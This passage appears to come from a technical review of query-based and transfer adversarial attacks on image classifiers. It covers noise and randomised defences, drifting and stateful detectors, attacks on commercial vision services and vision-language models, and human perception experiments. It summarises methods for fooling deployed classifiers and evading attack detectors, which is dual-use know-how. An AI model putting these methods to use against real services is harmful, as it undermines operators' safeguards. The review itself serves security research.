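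Noise and adversarial training work well together. Qin and colleagues ran Square, the score-based attack that changes random square patches, against networks. They allowed it 10,000 queries, set an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, and tuned it to each defence. The table gives Square's success rates.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| Standard with noise | 88.4% | 89.9% |
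| Adversarially trained | 50.1% | 84.1% |
| Adversarially trained with noise | 27.0% | 61.4% |

The adversarially trained networks could tolerate stronger noise (0.05 instead of 0.02), with a loss of 2 to 3.5 percentage points of clean accuracy.

A designer can also add the noise to the network's hidden layers. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Nguyen, Lao and colleagues, 2023) found that this can often confuse attackers more than adding noise to the input, for the same loss of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a small network's accuracy under the Square attack with 1,000 queries was 37.6% with hidden noise alone, 32.5% with adversarial training alone, and 77.8% with both. Against SignFlip, a label-only attack, a ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 20.5% to 82.5% with noise in the hidden layers and to 85.5% with noise in the input.

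The same noise can weaken some attacks much more than others. In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) added input noise of 0.01 to a CIFAR-10 network and allowed 1,000 queries. The success rate of Bandit, an attack that estimates gradients from small changes, fell from 82.7% to 11.6% under an ℓ2 limit. Square's success rate fell only from 99.4% to 80.5% under an ℓ∞ limit. The limits differ, but the gap fits the formula because Square's patches can change a pixel value by several times as much as the noise does.

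Some recent defences alter only the scores. The defence in *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) multiplies the network's raw scores by the same random positive number, and Javeri and colleagues adjust the scores without randomness to point attackers in a misleading direction. Neither method changes the top label, so neither protects against a label-only attacker. Nguyen and colleagues found that an earlier defence of the same type left SignFlip's results almost unchanged.

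### Whether averaging undoes the noise

An attacker can submit the same input several times and average the answers, or take the majority if the target gives only labels. Javeri and colleagues say that determined attackers can overcome random defences by averaging or using more queries. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues conclude that the randomized defences they tested, including input noise and random cropping, offer almost no extra robustness against label-only attacks. But studies by Byun and colleagues and by Qin and colleagues found that averaging gives attackers only limited help.

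Simon-Gabriel and colleagues compared attacks after equal numbers of rounds, with PopSkipJump using as many queries as each round needed. Byun and colleagues also compared attacks with equal numbers of queries. On a CIFAR-10 network with input noise of 0.01, they ran HopSkipJump with each query repeated up to 20 times. The dashes mark combinations they did not report.

| Total queries | No repeats | 5 times | 10 times | 20 times |
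|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 22.7% | 18.2% | – | – |
| 50,000 | 29.0% | 29.3% | 27.3% | – |
| 100,000 | 30.1% | – | 34.9% | 34.0% |
| 200,000 | 31.0% | – | – | 46.6% |

With 10,000 queries, repeating each query made the attack worse, because the attacker completed fewer steps. With 50,000, asking five times worked about as well as asking once, and with 200,000, asking 20 times worked much better. The success rate was still only about half the 86.4% that HopSkipJump reached on the noise-free network with 2,000 queries. The attacks that repeated queries also used the original short probes, so PopSkipJump might have needed far fewer queries.

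Under a fixed query limit, averaging repeated answers helps more when the attack needs few queries. In the ImageNet tests by Qin and colleagues, which allowed 10,000 queries in total, averaging ten answers raised Square's success rate from 64.7% to 82.9%. It slightly lowered the success rate of NES, a gradient-estimating attack, from 23.8% to 21.9%. Without averaging, successful attacks had taken an average of 93 queries with Square and about 2,500 with NES, so only Square had queries to spare for averaging.

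Attackers can also get around the noise without averaging. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argue in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* that randomness can make a defence less secure than its deterministic counterpart. An attacker who needs only one wrong answer can keep submitting the same picture. If a noisy classifier mislabels it 10% of the time, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. A single wrong answer would be a poor definition of success for measuring robustness, and Nguyen and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the classifier's average answer is wrong.

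An attacker can also avoid the noise by using a surrogate, because computing its gradients doesn't require querying the target. Byun and colleagues found that input noise alone was ineffective against an attack guided by surrogate gradients. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2020) study an attacker who labels a set of training pictures with the target's answers, trains a surrogate on them, and transfers attacks from it. Against such attacks, seven of the nine defences they tested improved security by less than 25% compared with an undefended network. Four of the nine transform the input at random, so the seven include at least two of these.

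### One set of errors, two query budgets

The same errors can hinder one attacker only slightly and nearly stop another. As an example, take the illustrative standard network from the theory section, with a flat boundary 0.1 away from a 224-by-224 colour photograph and an ℓ2 budget of 3.0. The attacker needs an estimate with a cosine of 1/30, which takes 263 probes if every answer is right. Suppose instead that each answer has an independent 25% chance of being wrong.

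The random errors increase the number of queries needed at every stage. An error-free binary search takes 26 queries to reach HopSkipJump's usual precision. With a 25% error rate, each answer carries at most 0.19 bits of information, so even an ideal noisy search needs about 137 queries. The attacker also has to query the final picture repeatedly, since a single wrong label could be a random error. If the classifier would label the picture correctly without the random errors, the chance that most of 19 answers are wrong is just under 1%.

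| Queries for | No errors | 25% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the boundary | 26 | 137 |
| Probing its direction | 263 | 1,051 |
| Checking the result | 1 | 19 |
| Total | 290 | 1,207 |

An attacker with 5,000 queries succeeds with or without random errors and leaves most of them unused. An attacker with 300 succeeds only if there are no errors. With errors, searching and checking leave 144 queries for probes, and the resulting estimate has a cosine of about 0.012. A path in that direction reaches the boundary after a distance of about 8, far outside the distance budget of 3.0. At the pace of Elsayed and colleagues' experiment, the error-free attack would take a person 16 minutes and the noisy one 65, if their judgement stayed the same throughout.

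The adversarially trained network in the same illustration has a boundary ten times as far away, so the attacker needs about 26,000 queries without errors and 105,000 when 25% of the answers are wrong. With 300 error-free queries, an attacker can tell the two networks apart because only the standard one fails. With 25% errors, neither network fails within 300 queries, so they look equally robust although neither boundary has moved. The attacker then needs about 1,200 queries to see the difference again.

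## Attacks on classifiers that change between queries

An attacker can eventually average out random errors, because they leave the underlying classifier unchanged. But the classifier itself may also change during an attack. Its owner may answer each query with a network drawn at random from a fixed pool, and averaging still works against this. The classifier may also drift, which makes averaging work much less well because old answers describe a boundary that has since moved. Or it may react to the attacker's own queries, for example by rejecting pictures that resemble earlier ones, so that every extra query can hurt the attacker.

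### A random draw from a fixed pool

Suppose three networks each answer a third of the queries. For a given picture, the long-run share of wrong answers is zero, a third, two-thirds or one, depending on how many of the networks mislabel it. An attacker can measure this share by submitting the picture often enough, so the pool behaves like a single classifier with noisy answers. Its average boundary is where the share crosses one half, which is also where a majority vote of the three networks would change.

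The multiplier for random errors in the previous section gives the increase in probes the attacker needs. With three equally likely networks, a point on the average boundary is at one network's own boundary, while the other two give opposite labels that cancel out. Only a third of the answers carry information, so the attacker needs 3² = 9 times as many probes as against one fixed network. For an odd number n of equally likely networks, the factor is n². It is smaller if the boundaries are so close together that each probe tests several at once. It is also smaller if the networks are not equally likely. If one network gives 90% of the answers, the attacker can aim at its boundary and needs only about 1.2 times as many probes.

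A single network can act as a very large pool of classifiers. The vision transformers in *Exploring Non-additive Randomness on ViT against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) randomly drop and reorder patches of the image for each query. They resisted query attacks such as Square better than transformers with earlier random defences did.

*MTDeep* (Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2017) tested pools of three standard networks on MNIST and six on ImageNet. The attacker knew every network in the pool but not which one would answer, and computed each perturbation on a single network. On MNIST, under the one-step attack from the panda example with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, the best single network mislabelled 88% of the pictures in its worst case. The pool mislabelled 76% when each network was equally likely to answer, and 70% when Sengupta and colleagues set the probabilities to limit the attacker's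 best result. On ImageNet, the pool labelled 42% of perturbed pictures correctly, compared with about 20% for most single networks.

The pools did better because a perturbation computed on one network often failed on the others. But the attacker never tried to fool several networks at once. *Moving Target Defense for Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (2019) points out that with only three to six known networks, one picture might fool them all.

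Adversarial training removed the advantage of choosing among networks at random with equal probability. The strongest attack on three adversarially trained MNIST networks fooled them on 20%, 10% and 40% of the pictures, an average of 23%, while the first network alone was fooled on at most 20% under any of the attacks. The strongest attack was tested on only 20 pictures, though, so the difference is less than one picture.

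### An attack that takes the networks one at a time

A pool can look much more robust than it is if the attacker treats it as one average network. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) examined pools of two networks. An adversarially trained network gave about 90% of the answers, and a second network, trained on pictures that fooled the first, gave the rest. Earlier work had attacked such pools with a version of PGD that follows the gradient of the average loss, and had found them roughly 15 percentage points more robust than a single adversarially trained network.

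That gradient can point between two boundaries, so that a step along it reaches neither. Suppose both boundaries are flat and lie at distance 1 from the picture, in perpendicular directions. A step of 1.2 straight towards either boundary fools one network, but a step of the same length in the direction halfway between them fools neither, because both boundaries are 1.41 away in that direction.

In Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack, ARC, the attacker takes each network in turn, estimates the shortest path to its decision boundary, and adjusts the perturbation to cross it. The attacker keeps each adjustment only if it doesn't raise the pool's average accuracy. The table gives robust accuracy with the usual ℓ∞ limits.

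| Dataset | Single network, PGD | Pool, averaged PGD | Pool, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.3% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| ImageNet | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

Under ARC, the best policy for the CIFAR-10 pool was to use the adversarially trained network for every query. Another pool contained three networks trained to have different weak spots, and each network resisted about 87% of the perturbations computed on the others. This pool's accuracy was 43.4% under averaged PGD and 14.9% under ARC.

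ARC is a white-box attack, so these results don't show how many queries a label-only attacker would need. No published experiment seems to run the same label-only attack on a randomly switching pool of standard networks and on one of adversarially trained networks. The nearest evidence comes from *BlackboxBench* (2023), a comparison of many attacks. In its tests of query attacks, adversarial training lowered the success rates, while inference-time defences mainly raised the number of queries. One would expect this if adversarial training moves the decision boundary and the other defences only make it harder to find.

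### How drift limits the value of old answers

If the decision boundary itself drifts between queries, an attack may fail even with an unlimited query budget. In an idealised model, the boundary is flat and its direction changes randomly, with correlation ρ from one query to the next. After k queries, the correlation with the original direction has fallen to ρ^k.

An answer that is k queries old therefore tells the attacker only ρ^k times as much about the present direction as a new one. The attacker does best by weighting each answer by ρ^k. The basic alignment formula still applies, but the number of queries gives way to an effective number of answers, which has a ceiling:

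$$q_{\text{eff}} \;\le\; 1+\rho^2+\rho^4+\dots \;=\; \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\cos] \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi d\,(1-\rho^2)}}$$

The table gives the ceilings for a 224-by-224 colour photograph (d = 150,528).

| Correlation ρ | Useful answers, at most | Expected cosine, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 0.005 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 0.015 |
| 0.999 | 500 | 0.046 |
| 0.9999 | 5,000 | 0.145 |

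An attacker who ignores the drift and takes a plain average of past answers does even worse. With ρ = 0.99, an average of the last 125 answers is as informative as about 41 new ones, and an average of the last 5,000 is only as informative as two.

Drift can also hide the difference between a standard network and an adversarially trained one. In the illustration from the earlier sections, an attacker needs about 260 useful answers to fool the standard network and about 26,000 to fool the adversarially trained one. With ρ = 0.999, the attacker can fool only the standard network. With ρ = 0.99, the attacker can't reliably fool either network with any number of queries, so the two look equally robust.

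Vicente, Kinouchi and Caticha, in *Statistical Mechanics of Online Learning of Drifting Concepts*, treat the same problem as one of learning. Their learner sees random inputs, each labelled yes or no by a rule whose direction drifts. For ρ = 0.99 and the same number of dimensions, their equations also give a ceiling of about 0.0145. They also derive better learning rules that use the learner's current guess, but for estimates this poor those rules reduce to a simple sum of the answers.

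Drift also limits an attacker who trains a surrogate on the target's answers. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) studies the case where a share Δ of all inputs may change label at each step. For linear classifiers, an error of the order of √(VC·Δ) remains however many labels the learner has seen. According to an older lower bound that the paper cites, a learner working with 150,528 pixel values can't guarantee an error below 1% if even one input in 28 million may change its label at each step. This bound describes the worst case, and many drifting targets would be easier to follow. The paper's method doesn't need the drift's speed in advance, as it uses the longest run of recent answers that a single classifier can fit with few mistakes.

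All these limits apply only if the target's boundary drifts away permanently. If the boundary only fluctuates around a fixed average, old answers remain partly useful and the attacker again faces the problem of noise. A person's lapses of attention may be such fluctuations, while practice may change their judgement permanently. Which row of the table fits a person is an open question.

### Networks that their owners replace

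The owner of a classifier can also change it at intervals. *Morphence-2.0* (Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete, 2022) describes a defence that uses a pool of ten networks and replaces all ten after every 1,000 queries. To make the networks differ, the owner adds random noise to copies of one original network, retrains each copy on differently altered pictures, and adversarially trains some of them. A detector sends pictures that look unlike the training data to the adversarially trained copies and all others to the standard copies. The most confident network in the chosen group then answers. This choice is not random, so the same picture gets the same answer until the owner replaces the pool.

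Amich and colleagues attacked the pools with SPSA, a score-based attack that estimates gradients from small random changes. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was 39.0% for the undefended network, 59.1% for a single adversarially trained network, and 70.1% for Morphence-2.0. Most of Morphence-2.0's gain over the single adversarially trained network seems to come from its detector, because an earlier version without the detector, also with nine of its ten copies adversarially trained, reached only 62.8%. The ℓ∞ limit was 0.3, nearly ten times the usual limit for CIFAR-10.

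They also tested the effect of replacement separately, by computing adversarial examples against the first pool and trying them on the next four. On MNIST, about 87% of the examples stopped working. On CIFAR-10 only 21% did, even though every network had been replaced. This may be because all the pools descend from the same original.

Amich and colleagues varied the number of adversarially trained networks in smaller pools of four. Accuracy under SPSA generally rose with the number of these networks on both datasets. Adversarial examples transferred least between members of mixed pools, which fits the evidence from *RobustBlack* that standard and adversarially trained networks have different weak spots. This experiment comes close to comparing standard and adversarially trained networks as changing targets, but the attacker could use scores, and Amich and colleagues didn't vary how fast the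 target changed.

### Networks that adapt while answering

Some classifiers adjust themselves to each picture before labelling it, or clean up the picture first, a step known as purification. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) retested nine such defences with stronger attacks. Six of the nine use no randomness and keep nothing from one picture to the next, so to an attacker with only query access they are fixed classifiers that answer slowly.

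How much the defences helped depended on the network they protected. Three of them protected networks that had no robustness of their own. Two of these were tested with the usual limit of 8/255. Their designers had reported robust accuracies of 51.0% and 69.7% on CIFAR-10, but Croce and colleagues measured 3.7% and 33.7%. The third reached only 5.6%, even with a smaller limit of 2/255. Five other defences protected networks that were already robust, and four of them made the network less robust, by between 1 and 5.5 percentage points.

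The fifth defence alters each picture to raise the network's confidence in the label it already gives. This disrupts score-based attacks but does not move the decision boundary. Croce and colleagues tested it with RayS, a label-only attack, using 10,000 queries, and robust accuracy was 66.6% with or without the defence. Its designers had also tried label-only attacks and found robust accuracy of 86.0% with or without it, close to the clean accuracy of 88.0%. Croce and colleagues suspect that the designers had used the attack incorrectly or stopped it too early.

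Weak tests are still a problem. *TARO* (2026), which introduces a newer purification method, notes that a purifier can seem much more robust than it is when tested with attacks that ignore its randomness or fail to compute gradients through it. Switching between purifiers may not help much, since *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that attacks computed with one purifier also worked against others in the same family.

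Other classifiers keep changes from one query to the next. In test-time adaptation, a network updates some of its weights or internal statistics with each batch of pictures it receives, which helps it cope with conditions missing from its training data. The attacker's pictures therefore influence the drift, contrary to the assumption in the drift calculation. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) reports that when 5% of a batch was malicious, targeted attacks on other pictures in the batch succeeded more than 92% of the time on ImageNet-C, a version of ImageNet with corrupted images. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) studies a more realistic case, in which the attacker and ordinary users query the same online model.

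This weakness still appears in recent work. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) tested five adaptation methods on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures and found success rates of 79 to 96%, compared with about 3% without an attack. A defence designed for such networks lowered the rates only to between 72 and 84%. These attacks exploit the adaptation, so they don't show how hard it is to follow a drifting boundary with a few labels. No published study seems to have run a label-only attack on both standard and adversarially trained versions of an adapting classifier.

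### Classifiers that react to earlier queries

Vicente and colleagues also consider a rule that always moves directly away from the learner's current estimate. This rule can keep the learner in error while moving far less than a randomly drifting one. Its loss of correlation per step can be smaller by a factor on the order of the number of dimensions.

A classifier's owner can see the attacker's queries, though not the attacker's estimate. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) introduced a defence that looks for the long series of very similar pictures that attackers often submit. In the general design that *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes, the system stores a compact description of every query and compares each new picture with the stored ones. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the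 system rejects the query or bans the account. The description may come from a neural network or, as in *Blacklight* (2020), from hashing, which produces short fingerprints that are quick to compare. A stricter threshold catches more attacks but also more ordinary users who submit similar pictures.

Stateful detection can be very effective against attacks that weren't designed to evade it. Blacklight detected between 95 and 100% of the older label-only attacks that Liu and colleagues ran against it. But *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) and *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) both report that attacks have evaded published defences of this kind. Newer detectors therefore use more than the similarity between individual pictures, such as the history of the whole query sequence or patterns in the classifier's successive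 answers.

A detector that stops an attack after a few queries can make a standard network look as robust as an adversarially trained one. The detector may do little against a transfer attack, because the attacker submits only the finished picture. Liu and colleagues tested adversarial training and the Blacklight detector separately, so their results don't show how standard and adversarially trained networks compare behind the same detector.

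People may also react to a series of similar pictures. Someone who has seen 200 versions of a photograph will probably recognise it and answer from memory, even if the latest perturbation would have misled a new viewer. An experimenter can avoid this by showing each person only one version and combining many people's answers. But people's decision boundaries differ, so the experimenter is then attacking classifiers drawn at random from a large pool.

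## Label-only attacks on commercial image recognition services

Google, Baidu and other companies sell image recognition over the internet. A customer submits a picture and gets back a few labels, usually with scores. The customer never sees the weights or the training data, pays for most queries, and may not notice when the company replaces the network. Of the systems researchers have attacked, these services give an attacker the access most similar to what an experimenter has to a human subject.

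### The 2018 attacks

Ilyas and colleagues modelled their three settings on commercial image recognition services. In the query-limited setting, the attacker sees scores for all classes but can afford only a limited number of queries. For example, a Clarifai service for detecting indecent pictures charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. In the partial-information setting, the attacker sees scores for only the top few classes, as in Google Cloud Vision. In the label-only setting, the attacker sees labels without scores, as in Google Photos.

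They measured how many queries an attack took in each setting on Inception-v3, an ImageNet network they could run themselves. The last column shows what their median query counts would cost at Clarifai's price.

| Setting | Success rate | Median queries | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query-limited | 99.2% | 11,550 | $22 |
| Partial-information | 93.6% | 49,624 | $113 |
| Label-only | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,474 |

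The label-only attack starts with a photograph of the target class and gradually changes it to look more like the original. The attacker needs to know which changes make the target label more secure, but has no score to measure this. The attacker therefore estimates a score by submitting 50 copies of the picture with slight random noise and counting how many keep the target label. Each gradient estimate combines 50 of these scores, so it takes 2,500 queries. This explains nearly all of the increase between the last two rows, because 50 times 49,624 is about 2.5 million. Later label-only attacks avoid most of these queries by working at the decision boundary, where a single label is informative.

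Ilyas and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision itself, but their attack used the service's scores, so it was not label-only. They didn't know how many classes the service had, the number of labels it returned varied, and its scores didn't behave like probabilities. In the one example they showed, which had an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1, they turned a photograph of a dog into a picture that looked like skiers but that the service labelled "dog", with a score of 91%. The service still returned "snow" (84%) and "ice" (65%) as well.

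### About 20 queries per picture

In 2026, Liu and colleagues ran DPAttack against four commercial services. The attack starts from noise patterned on the photograph. They submitted random ImageNet photographs, used only the top label, and counted any wrong label as a success. The table gives success rates, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets. ADBA is the older attack that starts by brightening the whole picture.

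| Service | ADBA, limit 0.05 | DPAttack, limit 0.05 | ADBA, limit 0.1 | DPAttack, limit 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagga | 83% (105) | 100% (20) | 99% (70) | 100% (16) |
| Google | 53% (28) | 100% (19) | 68% (26) | 100% (16) |
| Tencent | 33% (26) | 75% (20) | 56% (35) | 97% (16) |
| Baidu | 65% (26) | 90% (20) | 80% (27) | 99% (16) |

At the pace of Elsayed and colleagues' experiment, a person could answer 20 queries in about a minute. An attacker limited to 20 queries can evidently exploit weaknesses in these services from outside. However, the perturbations were large, with the two ℓ∞ limits about three and six times the customary 4/255. Liu and colleagues generally used 200 images per test but do not give a separate number for the services.

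In the version of DPAttack shown here, the attacker first uses queries to choose the size of the squares in the noise pattern, about 15 on a standard network. If this step took as many queries on the services, the search had hardly begun when the label changed. Another version uses squares of a fixed size, and with the larger limit, half of its successes on Imagga took four queries or fewer. Noise of this strength and texture may often change the top label without any search. Liu and colleagues compared DPAttack only with ADBA because the queries were expensive, so there is no success rate for random noise of the same strength.

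The services also took fewer queries to fool than networks in the laboratory. With the 0.05 limit, DPAttack needed up to 3,000 queries per image to succeed on every photograph against a standard ResNet-50. It needed even more against a large CLIP model labelling photographs from ObjectNet, which was designed to show objects in unfamiliar contexts. Liu and colleagues let the attacker see only CLIP's top choice from a fixed list of classes. The success rate was 39.5% within 50 queries, 78.5% within 1,000 and 88.5% within 3,000.

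The top labels from the companies' networks probably change more easily because there are so many possible labels, rather than because the networks are so much weaker than a ResNet-50.

### When a different label is a mistake

An ImageNet network has 1,000 classes, and a photograph normally has one correct label. Google Cloud Vision has tens of thousands of labels, and Baidu's service has more than 100,000. Several labels can be correct for the same picture. If any change in the top label counts as a successful attack, then a change from "dog" to "mammal" counts, even though both labels are correct.

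Scoring the answers against ImageNet's labels creates a different problem. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) tested transfer attacks on four Chinese services and also reported how often the services labelled the unperturbed pictures correctly. The second column of figures is for GRA, a transfer attack from 2023.

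| Service | Correct, unperturbed | Correct, after GRA |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 81.3% | 25.3% |
| Tencent | 47.0% | 17.5% |
| Baidu | 48.5% | 14.6% |
| Huawei | 64.3% | 34.2% |
| Average | 60.3% | 22.9% |

The services mislabelled 77% of the pictures after the attack, but they had already mislabelled 40% before it. If the perturbations never corrected a wrong label, GRA succeeded on about 62% of the pictures that the services had labelled correctly. This is still a high rate for an attack that makes no queries.

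A stricter definition of success helps. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) tested transfer attacks on Baidu's service, and one version of the test counted a success only if the correct label dropped out of the top five. It reports that its attack beat the others by at least five percentage points, but the test used 60 images, so five points amounts to three images. *DP-TRAE* (2025) tried to mislead Baidu's service about its top three labels. The attacker computed a perturbation on a surrogate model, then refined it with a limited number of queries. This succeeded on 92% of 50 images, many of them before the attacker had used all the queries.

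Targeted attacks avoid most of the ambiguity, because a picture of a strawberry can't reasonably be labelled "tench". *Everywhere Attack* (2025) shows a few pictures for which Google Cloud Vision returned the label the attacker wanted, including one labelled "American lobster" with a score of 0.89. These were transfer attacks too. Targeted attacks that use only the target model's labels still take many queries. According to Suya and colleagues, the best such attack in 2023 succeeded on about 20% of images within 10,000 queries, while attacks with access to all the scores succeeded almost every time.

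### Models that answer in words

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures in ordinary text instead of choosing from a list of labels. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (Ai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses only these answers. The attacker divides the picture into equal patches, blacks out each one in turn, and uses CLIP's text encoder to measure how much the meaning of the answer changes. The attacker then fills the most influential patch with noise and tries small random changes to it, combining those that move the answer further from the original. If the answer still hasn't changed enough, the attacker moves on to the next patch.

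This attacker gets more information than one who sees only a label. A sentence, unlike a label, can change by degrees, so the similarity between two answers works much like a score. The perturbation is also different, because it replaces whole regions of the picture with visible noise. The most influential patches may well be the ones that show the object in question, and if the noise hides that object, a different answer is hardly a mistake.

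An experimenter can avoid open-ended answers by asking a closed question, as Elsayed and colleagues did when they had people choose between two labels. *JECA^2* (2026) asked GPT-4V, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini Pro whether manipulated images were real or fake. It included only images that the model had recognised as fake before the attack, and counted unclear answers as failed attacks. These were transfer attacks, so it used the models' answers only to score them.

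### Rate limits, preprocessing and updates

Companies limit how fast customers can submit pictures. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) lists the limits for several face recognition services. The free version of Microsoft's Azure Face accepts 20 requests per minute, or one every three seconds, almost exactly the pace of the people in Elsayed and colleagues' experiment. The paid version accepts ten per second by default. At that rate, the 2.7 million queries of the 2018 label-only attack would take about three days instead of about three months. An attack with 20 queries takes a minute even on the free version, so these limits offer little protection against DPAttack.

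A service may also resize, crop or compress a picture before passing it to the network, so the attacker controls the submitted file but not what reaches the network. If the service halves the width and height by averaging each square of four pixels, it also halves the typical size of noise that moves each pixel up or down at random by ε. A coarse pattern that moves whole blocks of pixels the same way keeps its full strength. This should favour attacks such as DPAttack, whose noise tends to form patches, over attacks that rely on fine speckle. Attacks with very small probes may not work at all, because saving a picture as an 8-bit file can round the changes away. In the 2018 label-only attack, the noisy copies differed from the picture by at most 0.001 per pixel value, about a quarter of the smallest step in an 8-bit file.

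The company running the service can replace the network at any time. An update is unlikely during an attack that takes a few seconds, but another researcher who repeats the attack a few months later may be testing a different network. *JECA^2* therefore describes its results on closed models as snapshots, and recommends recording the exact model version, the date, the prompt and the full text of every answer.

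Tests on commercial services also tend to be small. Every query costs money, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that probing a service for weaknesses may break its terms of use. Some papers show only examples. *GreedyPixel* (2025), for instance, shows a score-based attack lowering the confidence scores that Google's and Amazon's services gave the correct label, sometimes to zero.

### Combinations that researchers have hardly tested

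In laboratory tests, the attacker's surrogate models were usually trained on the same ImageNet photographs as the target, but someone attacking a commercial service doesn't know what data it was trained on. Suya and colleagues surveyed attacks across 24 combinations of access and data and found none for half of them, which are marked here with a dash.

| Attacker's own data | No queries | Labels only | Top few scores | All scores |
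|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated, little or none | Tested | Tested | One attack | Tested |
| Unrelated, plenty | – | – | – | – |
| Partly matching, little | Tested | – | – | Tested |
| Partly matching, plenty | – | – | – | – |
| Same source, little | Tested | Tested | – | Tested |
| Same source, plenty | Tested | Tested | – | Tested |

Many commercial services return the top few scores, but only one of the 164 attacks in the survey, the partial-information attack from 2018, was designed for that case. Suya and colleagues built a stronger one by adapting the score-based Square attack to work with only the top score. It clearly beat the 2018 attack in targeted attacks with up to 100,000 queries. But SignFlip, a label-only attack, usually did better than both without using the score. Attackers evidently don't yet know how to use the scores that services return well, so a service may look more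 robust than it is.

The row for plenty of partly matching data is also empty, although anyone can download millions of photographs that resemble a company's training data. Experimenters who test people similarly get only labels, have plenty of photographs, and have no record of what each person has seen before.

Attackers can have many surrogate models even when they lack matching data. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) drew four surrogates at random from 20 public ImageNet networks for each step of a transfer attack. With a basic attack and an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255, the average success rate on eight other ImageNet networks was 88.4%, compared with 72.6% when the same four surrogates were used throughout. They report that the advantage carries over to commercial services and vision-language models.

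### Why the rates don't reveal the training method

With the 0.05 limit and 1,000 queries, DPAttack succeeded on 48.5% of photographs against an adversarially trained ImageNet network. It succeeded on 75 to 100% against the commercial services, mostly with far fewer queries. Nobody outside the four companies knows whether any of them uses adversarial training, and the services' long label lists could explain the higher success rates even if they all do. An adversarially trained network will still have decision boundaries close to many photographs if it has to choose between "dog", "mammal" and "retriever".

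A researcher could separate the two explanations by giving a standard network and an adversarially trained one the same long list of labels and attacking both with the same code. Without this comparison, the differences between services are hard to interpret. Tencent's lower rate of 75%, against 100% for Google, could come from more robust training, a shorter list of labels, or a preprocessing step that happens to weaken the noise.

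## Experiments that show people and networks the same perturbed images

An attacker who makes no queries can attack a person and a network in the same way. The experimenter computes perturbations on surrogates, then shows the perturbed pictures to people and to held-out networks, which played no part in the computation. The attack doesn't use the targets' answers, so random errors or changes in those answers don't affect the perturbations. They still make the results less precise, but testing more people on more pictures reduces this imprecision.

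### Cats, spiders and broccoli at a glance

Elsayed and colleagues used photographs from three pairs of classes: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. They perturbed each photograph until all ten of their surrogates gave it the other label in its pair. To make the attack more likely to work on people, they gave the surrogates a first layer that blurred the picture towards its edges, roughly as the human eye does. In the main test, every perturbation had an ℓ∞ size of 32 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is eight times the usual limit for ImageNet and was visible to people on the screen.

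People saw each image for 63 milliseconds, then a rapid series of random patterns. Such short exposures make a small effect on accuracy easier to detect, because people are already making some mistakes. They also give the brain little time to use its feedback connections, which the surrogate networks lack.

A visible perturbation might cause mistakes simply by making the picture harder to see. As a control, Elsayed and colleagues flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture. A flipped perturbation contains the same values but no longer lines up with the picture. It changed the held-out networks' answers on at most 1.5% of pictures.

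The table shows how often the unflipped perturbations fooled two held-out networks, and how many people were less accurate on pictures with those perturbations than on clean pictures or ones with flipped perturbations.

| Classes | Standard ResNet-50 fooled | Adversarially trained Inception-v3 fooled | People less accurate than on clean pictures | People less accurate than on flipped ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
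| Cats and dogs | 87% | 89% | 29 of 35 | 22 of 35 |
| Spiders and snakes | 85% | 87% | 19 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Broccoli and cabbage | 57% | 74% | 21 of 32 | 23 of 32 |

These counts don't show how much accuracy people lost. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports the loss for an experiment with the same design and group sizes, and apparently the same data. The error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval) with the perturbations than with the flipped versions.

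The effect on the held-out networks was therefore many times larger, although the attacker had not queried them either. Part of the difference may arise because the surrogates included networks with the same architectures as both held-out ones. The adversarially trained network did no better than the standard one, but its training used an early form of the method, from 2016, and the perturbations were much larger than those in standard robustness tests.

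In another test, with slightly larger perturbations of size 40, both of the available answers were wrong. People might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to call it a cat or a dog. In all three groups they chose the attacker's label more often than chance. Poor visibility can't explain this, because it would not favour either answer. The bias was clear when people answered quickly, but not statistically significant when they answered slowly.

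### Perturbations from adversarially trained surrogates

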